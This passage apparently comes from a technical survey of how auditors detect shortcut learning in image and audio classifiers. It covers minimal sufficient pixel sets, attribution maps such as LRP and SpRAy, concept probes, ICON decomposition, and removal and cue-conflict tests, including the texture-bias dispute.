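Kelly and colleagues used ReX to compare 15 networks on the same 1,000 ImageNet images. EVA Giant, a Transformer with about a billion parameters, needed 5.4% of the image on average, and one version of ConvNeXt V2 needed 5.0%. Inception V3 needed 23.9%. The sets of different networks overlapped little. The team measured overlap with the Dice coefficient:

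2 × shared pixels / (pixels in set A + pixels in set B)

The overlap score is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with nothing in common. Among the best networks of the five families, the average score ranged from 0.14, between EVA Giant and Inception V4, to 0.30, between a ConvNeXt and a Vision Transformer.

The low figures are partly due to the difference in size between the sets. If EVA Giant's set, at 5.4% of the image, lay entirely inside Inception V4's, at 23%, the coefficient would still be only about 0.38. If the two sets were placed at random, it would be about 0.09. The measured 0.14 is closer to the random figure, so these two networks seem to use mostly different parts of the image.

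The size of a set is useful only for comparing networks under the same search, stopping rule and images. For Inception v3, the sets averaged 23.9% of the image here but 9.1% in the earlier study by Carter and colleagues, although the earlier stopping rule was stricter. Carter and colleagues included only images that the network had classified with at least 90% confidence, and their search could pick scattered pixels, whereas ReX works through rectangles. The two studies may also have used different trained versions of the network. Even with the same tool, Kelly and colleagues found sets of about 14% for three versions of ResNet-152, while Chockler and colleagues found 3.3% for a ResNet-50.

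### Are the sets smaller when the network is wrong?

In three CIFAR-10 networks, Carter and colleagues found smaller sets for misclassified images than for correctly classified ones. This held at every confidence threshold they tried, and on images with added noise or blur. They conclude that errors tend to come from decisions based on little evidence. By contrast, Kelly and colleagues found that the average set was larger for misclassified images in all 15 of their networks. After allowing for differences between the networks, the increase was 2.6% of the image area. For EVA Giant, the average set covered 5.2% of the image when the classification was correct and 6.5% when it was wrong.

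The stopping rules could explain much of this. A 99% threshold includes only the errors the network made with at least 99% confidence. A network that is so sure of a wrong answer may well be responding to a small, strong pattern. The top-class rule includes every error, even those where the network was unsure. One of Kelly and colleagues' examples is a grey fox that the best networks labelled "hyena". If "grey fox" scored almost as high as "hyena", the search might have to add many pixels before "hyena" was ahead, even though the network was unsure.

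The studies also differ in their datasets, search methods and networks. CIFAR-10 has ten fairly distinct classes, while many of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are closely related and some of its labels are debatable. For one image labelled "home theater", several networks answered "television", which is also a reasonable answer. Running both stopping rules on the same network and images would show which difference matters. Until someone does this, an auditor who wants to use set size as a warning about single decisions has to check for each network whether errors are more common with small sets or large ones.

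### Why a small set does not show that the rest is ignored

Suppose a photograph of a gull has four patches containing the bill, the wing, the feet and some water. One classifier outputs "waterbird" if it detects the bill, the wing or the feet. Another does so only if it detects the bill.

Backward selection can return the same set for both classifiers. With the first, masking the water changes nothing, and neither does then masking the feet and the wing, because the bill is still visible. The search ends with the bill alone, but it could equally have ended with the wing or the feet, depending on how it broke ties. With the second classifier, it always ends with the bill.

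| What is visible | Answers to bill, wing or feet | Answers to bill only |
|---|---|---|
| Bill alone | Waterbird | Waterbird |
| Wing alone | Waterbird | Not a waterbird |
| Everything except the bill | Waterbird | Not a waterbird |
| Water alone | Not a waterbird | Not a waterbird |

The first classifier uses three core cues and still works if a branch hides the bill. The second clearly makes only partial use of the evidence. Both have the same minimal set because it shows only how little of the input is enough for the decision. To tell the classifiers apart, an auditor has to search for further sets or cover the bill and check whether the decision changes.

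Real networks behave like the first classifier on some images. Li describes a photograph of a school bus in which a small patch was enough for the network's decision, but removing that patch barely reduced the network's confidence. The group's beam search found more than one sufficient set of patches in about 30% of ImageNet images, counting two sets as different only if they shared at most one patch. The true share may be higher, since beam search can miss sets.

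Shitole and colleagues show these alternatives in a diagram they call a structured attention graph. The graph starts with up to three sufficient sets that overlap as little as possible. Each set branches into versions with one patch removed, then two, and the graph shows the network's confidence in each version. A branch stops when the confidence falls below 40%.

The team gave 60 students ten questions, each with two partly covered versions of an image, and asked which version the network would classify with more confidence. Students given the graph got 8.6 right on average, compared with 5.4 and 5.3 for students given one of two ordinary attribution maps, which is hardly better than guessing. The graph took longer to read, and its advantage shrank when the team removed either its lower levels or a feature that highlighted the relevant patches.

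### Alternatives and accumulated evidence

Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022), in *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*, distinguish two ways a network can handle missing parts of an input. A "disjunctive" network can make a confident decision from any of several small combinations of patches, as the first classifier above can classify from the bill, the wing or the feet. A "compositional" network gains confidence from many patches together, so removing one lowers its confidence a little but may not change the decision.

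They ran beam search on 5,000 ImageNet images and counted the sufficient sets for each. They then removed patches from each set one at a time and counted the smaller subsets that still gave at least half of the original confidence. A high count of these subsets suggests compositional behaviour. If a network needs every patch in a set, removing any one makes the confidence collapse, so few subsets qualify.

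| Network | Sufficient sets per image | Patches per set | Subsets with at least half the confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, original training | 6.8 | 7.3 | 297 |
| ResNet-50, newer training | 11.0 | 5.9 | 569 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 10.3 | 6.1 | 5,360 |
| Swin-T | 8.9 | 8.0 | 7,268 |
| DeiT-S | 9.0 | 7.7 | 2,408 |
| DeiT-S, distilled | 10.2 | 5.8 | 468 |

ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-T are convolutional networks, which pass small filters across the image. Swin-T and DeiT-S are Transformers. The distilled DeiT-S learned partly by imitating a convolutional network and became more disjunctive, with more and smaller sets and far fewer qualifying subsets. The set counts are higher than in the earlier beam searches because Jiang and colleagues also count sets that overlap heavily.

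Larger sets have more subsets (254 for eight patches, 62 for six), which exaggerates some of the differences in the last column. But ConvNeXt-T and the newer ResNet-50 have nearly the same number of sets, of nearly the same size, and their subset counts still differ by a factor of nine.

Jiang and colleagues traced much of this difference to normalization, a step that rescales the values inside a network. Batch normalization rescales each internal channel separately, while layer normalization rescales all the channels of one image together. When they replaced layer normalization with batch normalization, the count fell from 3,090 to 673 in a variant of ConvNeXt-T and from 4,276 to 943 in a variant of Swin-T. Accuracy on ImageNet did not fall. They suggest that batch normalization lets a few strong channels dominate the decision.

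The study provides no firm evidence on which behaviour is better. A disjunctive network can stay confident when part of an object is hidden, which helps if someone needs a definite answer. A compositional network becomes less confident as evidence disappears, which may give users a better idea of how much evidence was available. Both can use spurious cues. For example, a patch of water can be one of several alternatives in a disjunctive network or one of many contributions in a compositional network.

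### Necessary and complete sets

To separate cases like these, Kelly and Chockler use minimal necessary and minimal complete sets as well as minimal sufficient ones. A set is necessary if masking it alone changes the class, and complete if it is both sufficient and necessary.

An auditor needs more than one of these, as a third classifier for the gull shows. It answers "waterbird" only if it detects the bill, the wing and the feet together.

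| Classifier | Sufficient | Necessary | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bill only | Bill | Bill | Bill |
| Any of bill, wing or feet | Any one of the three | All three together | All three together |
| Bill, wing and feet required | All three together | Any one of the three | All three together |

If a search reports only the bill, the auditor can't distinguish the first two classifiers by their sufficient sets. The auditor can't distinguish the last two by their complete sets, but can distinguish all three by using both kinds of set.

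Kelly and Chockler approximate these sets in real images by adding pixels to a masked image in order of their ReX ranking while removing the same pixels from the original. When they removed the complete set from the ladybug photograph described earlier, the ResNet-50 classified the image as "leaf beetle". In a photograph of a colobus monkey, the complete set included the muzzle, and without that set the network classified the animal as a "guenon", another kind of monkey. The remaining pixels still contained enough evidence for the network to classify the animal as a monkey, but not to identify the species.

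Their method can also require a set of pixels to reproduce the network's original confidence. Across three networks and three image collections, about 4% of the image was enough for the class, but matching the confidence took about 53%. The networks therefore use pixels outside the small sets, but not all of the 53% is evidence for the class. In the washbasin photograph, the complete set gave a confidence of 0.76, and the search had to add pixels that lowered it to the original 0.60.

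A stricter kind of sufficient set must yield the same class whichever other pixels are visible. The small patch from the ladybug photograph fails this test. Every set that passes shares at least one pixel with every necessary set. If a passing set and a necessary set had no pixels in common, one could show the first and mask the second in the same image. The class would then have to stay the same because the first set is visible and change because the second is masked, which is impossible. Checking the stricter condition directly would require trying every possible masking of the other pixels, which is infeasible for a real photograph.

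### Masked images are unlike the training data

All of these searches run a network on images unlike its training images. If the network's answer changes when part of an image is masked, the cause may be the loss of evidence or the mask itself.

Carter and colleagues measured how large this effect can be. When they kept a random 5% of the pixels in CIFAR-10 images, networks trained on full images scored about 10%, the same as guessing, while networks trained on the reduced images scored 50% to 54%. On ImageNet, with a random 10% of the pixels kept, Inception v3 scored 0.75% when trained on full images and 64.5% when trained on reduced ones. The reduced images still contained plenty of information about the class, but networks trained on full images could not extract it.

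This is another reason to be cautious about the comparison of 15 networks. A network that performs poorly on masked images needs more of the image to return the right class, even if it relies on only a small part of an unmasked photograph. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that the large sets of the Inception networks may reflect this. EVA and ConvNeXt V2, the two families with the smallest sets, were first trained to reconstruct masked parts of images, so their small sets may be partly due to that training.

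A search that can switch thousands of single pixels on and off may also make the opposite error and find a mask that happens to trigger a class, much as an adversarial example does with tiny changes to an image. Carter and colleagues point out that, unlike adversarial examples, their method leaves the visible pixels unmodified. But it does change the masked pixels, which creates sharp edges that were not in the original image. This could explain why the 5% sets transfer poorly to other networks, but so could Carter and colleagues' own explanation, that different networks learn different real patterns.

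Li recommends limiting the search's freedom by using coarse patches or, at finer resolutions, by penalizing ragged masks. Li also recommends replacing the masked area with a heavily blurred version of the image to avoid hard edges. In tests by Shitole and colleagues, beam search explained more images with the same number of patches when they blurred the masked area than when they replaced it with zeros. But a blurred image can still contain cues, such as the blue of the sea, so Li's group checks that the network's confidence on the fully blurred image is close to zero.

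An auditor can repeat the search with more than one kind of masking. If a set is sufficient against a grey background, a blurred one and the background of another photograph, the result probably doesn't depend on one kind of mask.

### What the choice of pixels gives away

A mask can also reveal the label through its shape. If a search keeps every pixel of a gull and masks the rest, filling the gull with plain grey still leaves the outline of a bird. The classifier could therefore answer correctly without using the colours or textures of the kept pixels.

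The problem is more serious when researchers train a new network on masked images, because the network can learn from the masks themselves. Carter and colleagues trained networks this way to show that their 5% sets contained real statistical patterns. They used one network to choose the pixels in both the training and the test images, then trained new networks on only those pixels. The new networks scored almost as well as networks trained on full images, even when their design differed from that of the network that chose the pixels. The team concludes that the sets contain a valid signal that any design can use.

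Their figures suggest that the choice of pixels supplied part of that signal:

| Network that chose the pixels | Its accuracy on them | New network | New network's accuracy on the chosen pixels | Usual accuracy of that design on full images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 94.8% | ResNet20 | 94.9% | 92.5% |
| ResNet18 | 94.8% | VGG16 | 94.9% | 93.7% |
| ResNet20 | 92.5% | ResNet18 | 92.5% | 95.2% |
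| ResNet20 | 92.5% | VGG16 | 92.5% | 93.7% |
| VGG16 | 93.3% | ResNet20 | 92.1% | 92.5% |
| VGG16 | 93.3% | ResNet18 | 92.6% | 95.2% |

The new network's accuracy follows that of the network that chose the pixels, not its own usual accuracy. When the stronger ResNet18 chose the pixels, the ResNet20 did better with 5% of them than it normally does with the whole image. The most likely explanation is that the choice of pixels reveals the first network's prediction. Backward selection keeps the pixels that favour the class the first network predicted from the whole image, so the new network can recover that prediction from which pixels remain, their colours, or both.

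Random pixels can't reveal an answer in this way, so they give a fairer measure of how much information a small part of an image contains. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was about 50% with random pixels and over 90% with chosen ones. On ImageNet, Inception v3 reached 64.5% after training on a random 10% of the pixels and 71.4% with a chosen 10%, so most of its accuracy did not depend on which pixels were chosen.

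This objection applies mainly to the retraining experiments. The original networks were not trained on masks, so they could not have learned a code from them, but a mask shaped like a gull could still affect their output. An auditor can check for this by applying the same mask to a plain grey image or to a photograph of something else. If the network still classifies the image as "waterbird", the mask's shape is enough for that output, and the set is not good evidence that the network uses the pixels inside it.

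## Finding recurring shortcuts across a dataset with explanation methods

A minimal sufficient set describes one decision about one image. To find out whether a network uses the same spurious cue in hundreds of images, an auditor can compute an attribution map for each image and have a program sort the maps into groups. Computing that many maps is feasible because each of the two kinds described below takes only one forward and one backward pass through the network.

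### Computing a map

The simplest maps use the gradient. If f(x) is the network's score for a class and x_p is one input value, such as the brightness of a pixel, the pixel's attribution is

S_p = |∂f/∂x_p|

This measures how much the score changes when the pixel changes slightly. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides up the score itself. It starts with f(x) at the output and works back one layer at a time, giving each unit a share in proportion to its contribution:

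R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_k z_kj) × R_j

R_j is the relevance of unit j, and z_ij is the contribution to unit j from unit i in the layer below, usually i's activation times the connecting weight. In the basic version, the relevances of all the pixels add up to f(x).

Suppose a tiny network has two inputs, bill = 1 and water = 3, and computes its "waterbird" score like this:

- h₁ = 3 × bill + water = 6
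- h₂ = water = 3
- f = 2 × h₁ + h₂ = 15

A small increase in the bill input raises f by 6 times that amount, and a small increase in the water input raises it by 3 times. LRP first splits the 15 into 12 for h₁ and 3 for h₂. Bill and water each contributed 3 to h₁, so each gets half of h₁'s 12. Water also gets the 3 from h₂.

| Input | Value | Gradient | LRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bill | 1 | 6 | 6 |
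| Water | 3 | 3 | 9 |

The gradient map highlights the bill because the score is more sensitive to the bill than to the water, while the LRP map highlights the water because more of the score comes from it. Both maps are correct, so an auditor has to know which method produced a map before drawing conclusions from it.

### The tag on the horse pictures

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues made the best-known discovery with such maps in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019). They applied LRP to a neural network and a Fisher vector classifier, which is an older design. Both were trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs, and both recognized horses well. The neural network's maps highlighted the horse and rider, but some of the Fisher vector classifier's maps highlighted the lower left corner, where a tag named the photograph's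 source. Nobody had noticed that about a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag.

The team then cut the tag out of horse pictures. This weakened the Fisher vector classifier's decision but left the neural network's almost unchanged. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse".

Looking through maps one at a time is slow, so the team introduced spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which groups them automatically:

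1. Compute an LRP map for every image of a class.
2. Shrink the maps to the same small size.
3. Compute the similarity of each pair, for example as exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance between the two maps and σ sets how fast similarity falls off. Maps at a distance of σ have a similarity of 0.61, and maps at 4σ have 0.0003.
4. Put the similarities in a table S, put its row totals in a diagonal matrix D, and compute the eigenvalues of I − D⁻¹S. Each well-separated group produces one eigenvalue near 0, so four small eigenvalues followed by a jump suggest four groups.
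5. Sort the maps into that many groups and inspect some from each.

For horses, SpRAy found four groups of maps. One group highlighted a horse and rider, and another highlighted hurdles and other riding equipment. The other two highlighted the tag, one in upright pictures and one in wide ones.

SpRAy also exposed a shortcut in the neural network that the team had missed when they inspected maps from all 20 classes by eye. The network recognized aeroplanes partly by the padding added to make the photographs square, which was mostly plain blue for aeroplanes. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (2025) applies SpRAy to brain scans and traces a shortcut to another image preparation step, the removal of the skull from the scans.

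### Clustering with planted cues

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, had much less success with SpRAy. They built sets of 1,000 images, 500 per class, in which a spurious cue matched the class 98% of the time, leaving ten mismatched images in each class for SpRAy to find.

| Spurious cue | Correct among images picked out, class A | Correct among images picked out, class B |
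|---|---|---|
| Brightness of the background | 10 of 10 | 9 of 11 |
| Opacity of a watermark | 6 of 30 | 7 of 12 |
| Colour cast of a hospital's tissue slides | No usable group | 8 of 11 |
| Gender, when classifying hair as blond or not | No usable group | No usable group |

Even these results took a lot of manual work. Standard clustering programs almost never produced usable groups, so Delzer and Bender drew most of the groups by hand on two-dimensional plots, after trying many settings. They also knew which cue they were looking for, and doubt that someone who didn't could get the same results.

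The test was harder than the original one because the watermark was in every picture and only its opacity varied, whereas the horse tag was either present or absent. Delzer and Bender also needed an accurate label for every image, because they wanted to use the labels to correct the network. An auditor who only wants to discover a shortcut doesn't need such accurate labels. The group of 30 in the table contains six of the ten mismatched images in its class, and 30 images are much quicker to look through than 500.

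SpRAy also grouped images by cues that nobody had planted. Some tissue slides had a black bar across part of the image, and by chance all were in the same class. In the hair task, SpRAy often grouped the faces by background colour. An auditor would want to know about such cues but would still have to check whether the network relies on them.

Newer methods try to make the search more systematic. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) divides images into blocks, ranks the blocks by attribution, and uses permutation tests to check whether the rankings differ between models by more than chance. *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification* (2025) combines attributions over meaningful segments, such as the eyes, and could detect a planted watermark shortcut once about 15% of the training images had the watermark.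 *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) groups attribution maps for cases where the cue is unknown and may vary from image to image. All three methods depend on the maps accurately showing what the network uses.

### Maps highlight what stands out

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested this assumption by adding a watermark to pictures of cats and dogs. They trained networks on three versions of the same 9,600 pictures. In one version, the watermark was on 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures. In another, it was on half of each, so it carried no information about the class. The last version had no watermarks.

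The networks trained on the first version learned the shortcut. Their AUC was 0.92 on similar test pictures but 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs. The team then computed maps with five attribution methods, including two versions of LRP, and divided the average attribution in the watermarked area by the average over the whole picture.

This ratio was about 2 when the test picture had a watermark and about 1 when it did not, whichever version the network had been trained on. It was highest for networks trained without watermarks. Whether a network had learned the shortcut or had been trained with uninformative watermarks explained at most 3% of the variation in the ratio.

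The maps mostly followed brightness and sharp edges. When the team reversed the colour encoding so that dark pixels had the high numbers, the pictures and the networks' accuracy stayed essentially the same. But with two of the five methods, the watermark now lowered the attribution of its area instead of raising it. This may be because each LRP score depends on the size of the input's number. In the tiny network above, the score equals the gradient times the input's value, so an input with a larger number gets a larger score.

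The study used one network design and each method's default settings. It also took absolute values, which discards the difference between evidence for and against "dog". Even so, it removes much of the support for treating a highlighted watermark as evidence of a learned shortcut. *RoentMod* (2025), a paper on chest X-rays, cites earlier findings that randomizing a network's weights can leave its maps nearly identical.

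The horse result is still credible because Lapuschkin and colleagues tested it by cutting out the tag and pasting it elsewhere. An auditor can also compute maps of the same images for a second network trained without the suspected cue. If both networks' maps highlight the cue equally, the highlighting is not evidence that the first network learned it.

### Reading a concept from the activations

A map shows a location, but several cues can share a location, such as the colour and the shape of a wing. Concept methods start with a named property instead. The auditor collects images with and without it, records the activations of one layer, and trains a linear classifier, called a probe, to tell the two sets apart. If the probe is accurate, the concept is readable from that layer. The probe's weights form a concept activation vector v, and the network's sensitivity to the concept is

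S = ∇f · v

where ∇f is the gradient of the class score with respect to the layer's activations.

A concept that a probe can detect in a layer may have no effect on the decision. Suppose a layer has one unit that responds to the bird and another that responds to water, and the class score f is 4 times the bird unit plus 0 times the water unit. A probe can detect water perfectly from this layer, using the direction v = (0, 1). But ∇f is (4, 0), so the sensitivity ∇f · v is 0.

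A probe can predict a concept that the network does not compute. If the layer has only the bird unit, a probe can predict "water" whenever that unit indicates a waterbird, which is right 95% of the time in the Waterbirds training set. The probe's accuracy then comes from the correlation between bird type and background in the auditor's images.

Concept vectors are still useful for searching. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025) starts with a few images in which an auditor has found a spurious cue, computes a vector from them, and uses it to retrieve more images with that cue.

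### ICON decomposition

Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, propose a way to reduce the false alarms caused by correlated concepts. They measure how much of the variation in a layer's activations each concept explains after allowing for the other concepts and the class label:

1. Record the layer's activations for a few hundred images for which every concept is known, and add the class label to the list of concepts.
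2. Find the weighted mix of concepts and the weighted mix of activations that vary together most strongly. Subtract this pair from the data and repeat until a new pair adds less than 1%.
3. In each mix, credit the concepts in order of weight. Each concept gets credit only for variation that the stronger ones have not already explained.

The concepts' shares and the unexplained share add up to 1 in every layer, so the auditor can follow a concept from the input to the output. For the network with only a bird unit, most of the credit would go to the class label and almost none to water.

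The team tested ICON on skin-cancer classifiers by adding a microscope lens image to some of the melanoma pictures. They audited one network, trained without the lens, using image sets in which the correlation between lens and melanoma ranged from 0.30 to 0.94. In the last two layers, ICON always gave the lens less than 1% of the total score for all concepts, while the probe's score for the lens rose with the correlation, to as much as 12% of the total.

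In networks trained with the lens, the lens's share of the output rose with the strength of the shortcut, reaching 43% of what the listed concepts explained. The early layers encoded the lens whether or not the network had learned the shortcut, but the lens kept a large share up to the output only in networks that had learned the shortcut.

ICON also produced a clear result for a network that identified binge drinkers from brain scans with 60.0% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. It attributed the network's output mainly to the person's sex. The probe ranked sex highly as well, along with several health measures and drinking itself. When the team retrained the network on a subset of people in which sex and drinking were uncorrelated, accuracy fell to 53.3%, though the smaller training set may account for some of the fall.

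For a network that predicts a person's age from a brain scan, the probe ranked employment status highest after age, but ICON assigned it almost no importance. The team then tested whether the prediction depended on each of eight concepts beyond what age and the other concepts explained. It depended on three, which did not include employment status and were the same three that ICON had ranked highest after age.

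ICON can only assess concepts that the auditor has listed. In the age network, 22% of the variation in the output remained unexplained, possibly because a concept was missing from the list or because the network encodes a listed one non-linearly. If a network uses two correlated cues, the crediting rule may also give the stronger one credit that belongs partly to the weaker one. Rane and colleagues recommend confirming ICON's findings with targeted tests.

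### Shortcuts in sound recordings

In *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026) looked for shortcuts without starting from a list of concepts. They paired each of five target sounds with another sound that often accompanies it, and built two training sets per pair. In the contaminated set, every clip of the target sound also contained the accompanying sound, while in the clean set none did. Each set had 500 clips for each of the five classes, and they trained a separate network on each of the ten sets.

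A shortcut counted as learned if a network trained on contaminated clips did significantly worse on test clips without the accompanying sound. Each score below is the average of the network's accuracy on target clips and its accuracy on other clips, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Pair | Trained clean, tested clean | Trained contaminated, tested contaminated | Trained contaminated, tested clean | Shortcut learned | Clue in the pipeline's output |
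|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applause and laughter | 0.899 | 0.943 | 0.868 | Yes | "Laughter" |
| Bird and wind | 0.762 | 0.889 | 0.713 | Yes | "Continuous Sound" |
| Car and male speech | 0.807 | 0.897 | 0.767 | Yes | "Male Speech" |
| Liquid and female speech | 0.829 | 0.847 | 0.579 | Yes | "Speaking" |
| Dog and clock | 0.856 | 0.791 | 0.797 | No | None |

To find the shortcuts, the team's pipeline divides a clip into 100-millisecond segments, masks different combinations of them, and estimates how much each segment affects the network's output. It keeps the most important 10% of segments and silences the rest. Six audio-language models then describe what remains. A text model condenses the descriptions of 30 clips per class into a few recurring concepts, and the pipeline keeps those that at least three of the six models support.

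The pipeline clearly named three of the four learned shortcuts. For the fourth, birds and wind, it produced only "Continuous Sound", although one of the six models, Audio Flamingo Next, identified wind. An auditor who listened to those clips could probably identify the shortcut. For the dog network, which had not learned a shortcut, the output did not mention a clock.

Some of the other concepts were mistakes by the audio-language models, such as "Explosion" for applause and "Sneezing" for a small dog. The clean applause network also produced "Crowd Noise", and 21 of the 30 clips did have crowd-related labels. The team counts this as discovering an unplanned shortcut but did not test whether the network relied on crowd noise.

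Bolaños and colleagues point out that "Laughter" and the other accompanying sounds never appeared for the clean networks. This is weak evidence, because those networks' clips seem to have come from the clean sets, which contain no such sounds. Running the clean networks on contaminated clips would be a better control. If the pipeline still produced "Laughter", the concept would reflect the recordings and not the network, as with the watermarks in the study by Clark and colleagues. The dog network provides part of this control, since its clips did contain clocks, but a ticking clock may be easier to miss than a voice.

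### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

In most of these experiments, the researchers had planted the cue and knew what to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied auditors who don't know what the cue is. They planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs. They counted a network as defective only if adding the cue to images of other classes switched its answer to the class associated with the cue more than 85% of the time, and as normal only if this happened at most 10% of the time.

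For the tag on hand X-rays, the team scored each map by its similarity to an ideal map that highlights only the tag, with 1 meaning identical. Maps from four attribution methods scored 0.65 to 0.81 on the defective network and 0.46 to 0.61 on the normal one, so they highlighted the tag even when the network did not rely on it. On images without the tag, the maps did not clearly reveal the defect. All four methods worked poorly on the blurred background, even when the team knew about it.

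A concept method produced fewer false alarms. When the team tested for the planted cues by name, the method detected the tag and the stripes but not the blur. When the planted cue was not among the concepts tested, the scores of those concepts did not reveal the defect.

The team also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to rate how likely they were to recommend using a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Some were told about possible spurious cues. The table gives the median ratings.

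| Explanation shown | Not told: normal | Not told: defective | Told: normal | Told: defective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only people who had been told about spurious cues and saw concept scores rejected the defective classifier. The maps lowered the median rating from 4 to 3, the middle of the scale, so they made people more hesitant but did not lead them to reject the classifier.

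*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanation methods may be effective at detecting unknown cues. But a method that produces different explanations for defective and normal networks may not help an auditor, who usually has only one network and doesn't know what a normal explanation would look like.

Later user studies suggest that presentation matters. In *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), a study with 1,150 participants, people who saw uninformative maps predicted a classifier's decisions less well than people who saw no explanation. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) compared five ways of visualizing explanations of biased models. The better people understood the visualization, the more bias they saw and the less they trusted the models. By contrast, *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026),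 a study with 83 participants, found that additions such as accuracy statistics could lead people to support a discriminatory model. Many people already know to look for cues such as race and gender, so a hospital tag or a blurred background may be even easier to overlook.

### What a clean map rules out

If the maps highlight only the birds, the explanation method gave little weight to the backgrounds of the images inspected. That makes a visible, localized shortcut less likely, provided that the cue was present in those images. If a fifth of the horse pictures carry a tag, a random sample of 20 of them has about a 1% chance of including no tagged pictures. But if a cue appears in only 1% of images, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of missing it.

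A map that highlights only the object doesn't rule out a spurious cue inside it. One of Delzer and Bender's tasks was to judge the maturity of ovarian follicles, which depends on their layers of cells. In the training data, mature follicles also tended to be larger. A map that highlights the whole follicle looks right whether the network uses the layers or the size.

A clean map also doesn't show that the network would ignore the background in other photographs. The classifier described earlier gives a gull 3 points for its bill and 2 for the water, and uses only the larger number. Changing the water slightly doesn't affect the score, so the gradient for the water is 0. An LRP rule that passes all the relevance to the larger input also gives the water 0. Both maps would be clean, but if a branch hid the bill, the classifier would base its answer on the water.

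## Testing reliance by removing or contradicting a cue

Maps and concept scores can point to a cue, but to test whether a network relies on it, an auditor has to change the cue and see whether the output changes. Lapuschkin and colleagues removed a cue by cutting the tag out of horse pictures, and made two cues contradict each other by pasting the tag onto a picture of a car.

### What each design measures

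A removal test suppresses one cue, leaves the others in place as far as possible, and measures how much accuracy the network keeps:

retained accuracy = accuracy without the cue / accuracy on the original inputs

A contradiction test, usually called a cue-conflict test, combines cues that indicate different classes and counts which class the network names. For shape and texture, the usual score is

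shape bias = n_shape / (n_shape + n_texture)

where n_shape is the number of answers that match the shape and n_texture the number that match the texture. Answers that match neither don't count.

Removing a cue and contradicting it can give opposite impressions of the same network. Suppose two classifiers each give a class 3 points if the texture matches and 2 if the shape matches. The first outputs the class with the most points, while the second outputs a class only if it has at least 4 points.

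| Image | Most points wins | At least 4 points needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cat | Cat | Cat |
| Cat with its texture removed | Cat | No answer |
| Cat with its shape removed | Cat | No answer |
| Cat's shape with elephant's texture | Elephant | No answer |

The left-hand classifier follows texture whenever the cues conflict, yet removing texture doesn't reduce its accuracy. The right-hand classifier needs both cues, but a conflict test can't show this because it excludes all of that classifier's answers. Contradicting a cue therefore tests which cue a classifier follows when they disagree, while removing one measures how much the classifier depends on it.

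An auditor needs a contradiction test if a cue may point to the wrong class in use, as when a waterbird stands on land, and a removal test if the cue may be missing, as when a wildlife camera switches to black and white at night. Shuffling a cue's values across examples, as Shah and colleagues did with their slabs, mixes the two tests, since a shuffled value is wrong for some examples and right for others. *The Shape of Events* (2026) runs both tests on the same networks, comparing nine versions of a ResNet-34 on cue-conflict images and also examining accuracy on images without colour or texture and on images with shuffled patches.

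### The texture dispute

The cat with elephant skin described earlier comes from *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues, 2018). The team took 160 pictures of objects and 48 pictures of textures from 16 everyday classes and combined them using style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another. This produced 1,280 images with the shape of one class and the texture of another.

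Among the answers that matched either cue, 95.9% of people's answers matched the shape, compared with 22.1% of a ResNet-50's and 17.2% to 42.9% for three other convolutional networks. This share, called the shape bias, rose to 81% for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet pictures repainted in the styles of random paintings, which made texture useless for telling the classes apart.

The team used only object and texture pictures that all four networks classified correctly. The networks could therefore recognize the textures, but their success on the object pictures doesn't show that they could recognize shapes alone, because those pictures also had textures. The networks did much worse than people on plain black silhouettes. Geirhos and colleagues note that silhouettes are very unlike the photographs the networks were trained on, which is why the team turned to conflict images.

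Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, raise three objections to this experiment:

- The "texture" included other cues, such as colour and local shape. A bottle texture, for instance, could be a picture of many bottles.
- Style transfer spread the texture over the background as well as the object, so it covered more of the image than the shape did.
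- People answered by clicking on icons that showed silhouettes, which may have steered them towards shape.

Good evidence supports the objection about backgrounds. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) tested a ResNet-50 on the same images after removing the texture around the object, and then after shrinking the object as well. The shares below are out of all answers and are calculated from the paper's published figures.

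| Images | Answer matches shape | Answer matches texture | Neither | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14% | 52% | 34% | 21.4% |
| Background texture removed | 44% | 22% | 34% | 66.3% |
| Background removed, object shrunk to 50% | 50% | 7% | 43% | 87.7% |

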